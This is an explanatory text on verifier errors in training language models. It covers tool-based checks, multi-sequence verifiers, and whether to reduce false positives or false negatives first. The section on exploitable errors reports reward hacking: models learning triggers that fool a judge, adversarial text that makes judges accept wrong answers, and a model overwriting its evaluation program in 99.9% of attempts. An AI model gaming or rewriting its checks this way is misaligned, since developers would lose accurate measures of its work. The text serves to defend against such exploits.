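Verifiers make fewer common mistakes if they use different evidence. Small language models, for example, are bad at checking arithmetic in their heads. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, found that a model with a billion parameters became much less reliable at checking a sum as the number of terms grew, and that letting it write and run code removed most of the decline. Their method has three steps:

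1. For each candidate solution, the model writes code that recomputes the result, and an interpreter runs it.
2. The model compares the output with the solution and discards the solution if they disagree.
3. A reward model scores the remaining solutions, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

For questions of fact, the verifier searches reference documents instead of using the interpreter. With tool-based checks and repeated sampling, Llama-3.2 1B did better on MATH than the much larger Llama-3.1 8B. The method requires first training the small model on a larger model's examples of both kinds of check.

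A tool catches only the mistakes it tests for. Suppose 70% of a verifier's false positives contain a calculation error and the tool finds 90% of these. A false positive rate of 5% then falls to 1.9%. More calculation checks could not bring it below 1.5%, because the other 30% of false positives contain only other kinds of error, such as setting up the wrong equation. Code that solves the wrong equation still runs and gives the same wrong result.

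A verifier that scores each answer separately misses the evidence in the other candidates. Weighted voting uses that evidence only by adding up the scores of answers that agree. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network that reads the generator's internal representations of all the answers at once and estimates the chance that each is correct. With 64 candidates, the network improved the accuracy of the selected answer by up to 6% over strong alternatives. Scoring 16 answers took 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that reads the solutions and writes out its choice.

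A second version scores intermediate answers while the generator is still running and stops all the attempts once one score passes a threshold. It reached the same accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time. The network needs labelled answers for training and access to the generator's internal states, so a developer can't use it with a model available only through an online service. It also can't supply knowledge that the candidates lack. If nearly all of them share a mistake, the network may score the wrong answer higher because they agree.

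### Errors that the model learns to exploit

One defence against exploitable errors is to replace the verifier with a trusted check, or oracle, some of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, when training would otherwise have plateaued, using the oracle on every tenth step meant that progress was only delayed. Preventing collapse required the oracle on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

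Occasional trusted checks do little to discourage a model from exploiting the verifier. If a trusted check replaces the verifier 10% of the time, a trick that always fools the verifier still gets an average reward of 0.9. A model that starts out solving a fifth of its problems averages only 0.2 for honest attempts. A small number of human labels is therefore more useful for discovering the trick, so that someone can repair the verifier, than as an occasional reward.

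Another defence is to train the judge on its own failures. Li and colleagues, whose pass/fail judge led half of their training runs to collapse, searched for short pieces of text that made it accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject those answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the mean number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The drop in the mean overstates the typical improvement because a few runs had very many false positives, but those runs mattered most. The retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two data sets.

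Retraining fixes only the weaknesses the search found. A new search found other pieces of text that fooled the retrained judges on 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. A developer who relies on this defence therefore has to repeat the search as training continues, preferably on answers from the current model. The evidence is also limited to a single pairing of model and judge. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject truncated answers, after which it accepted generic openings only 0.1% of the time, but they did not test it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

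When an exploit depends on the surrounding software, closing the loophole can be simpler. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents where stricter grading environments cut the share of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In another study, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it, and did so in 99.9% of its attempts. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the cheating, and they lowered the reward for attempts that showed it. Cheating fell to 24.9% of attempts, but the share of coding problems the model solved rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%. Denying the model write access to the evaluation program would have been a more complete fix.

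### Which error to reduce first

A developer with a limited budget often has to choose between finding more correct answers and accepting fewer wrong ones. The table compares halving the false negatives with halving the false positives, starting from a verifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05. The errors are random, and training speed is relative to a perfect verifier.

| Result | Before repair | Half the false negatives | Half the false positives |
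|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, 2% solve rate | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| Tasks with a correct accepted answer in 32 samples, 2% solve rate | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Training speed, 2% solve rate | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| Training speed, 50% solve rate | 76% | 85% | 79% |
| Training speed, 80% solve rate | 63% | 77% | 65% |

For a retry loop, the developer should reduce false positives first, because they limit the accuracy the loop can reach, while a false negative usually just leads to another attempt. Fixes are most valuable on hard tasks, where wrong answers make up most of what the verifier accepts. If the system uses best-of-N, the developer should start with the wrong answers that receive the highest scores. If the budget allows only one or two attempts, reducing false negatives should come first, because the system may not produce another correct answer after the verifier rejects one.

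For a data filter, the place to start is the tasks on which nearly every answer passes or the accepted answers share one mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong code that earned a reward. Someone building a data set can also drop such tasks, whereas someone using a retry loop needs an answer to the task at hand. After that, it is more useful to reduce false negatives on hard tasks, particularly persistent ones, because extra samples can make up for random rejections but not for a test that rejects every correct answer.

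For reinforcement learning, the first errors to fix are the exploitable ones, however rare they are at the start. If an audit of accepted answers finds no feature that the wrong ones share across tasks, reducing false positives helps more while the model rarely succeeds, and reducing false negatives helps more later, as the table's last three rows show. In this example, the two repairs help equally at a solve rate of about 15%.

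This may settle a disagreement that Gupta and Joshi describe as open. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, while Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise J. Precision is the better guide when solve rates are low, and J is better when they are higher. The audit of coding tasks by Zhang, Xu and colleagues fits this pattern, since their model already solved more than half of the benchmark tasks and only repairing false negatives measurably improved it.
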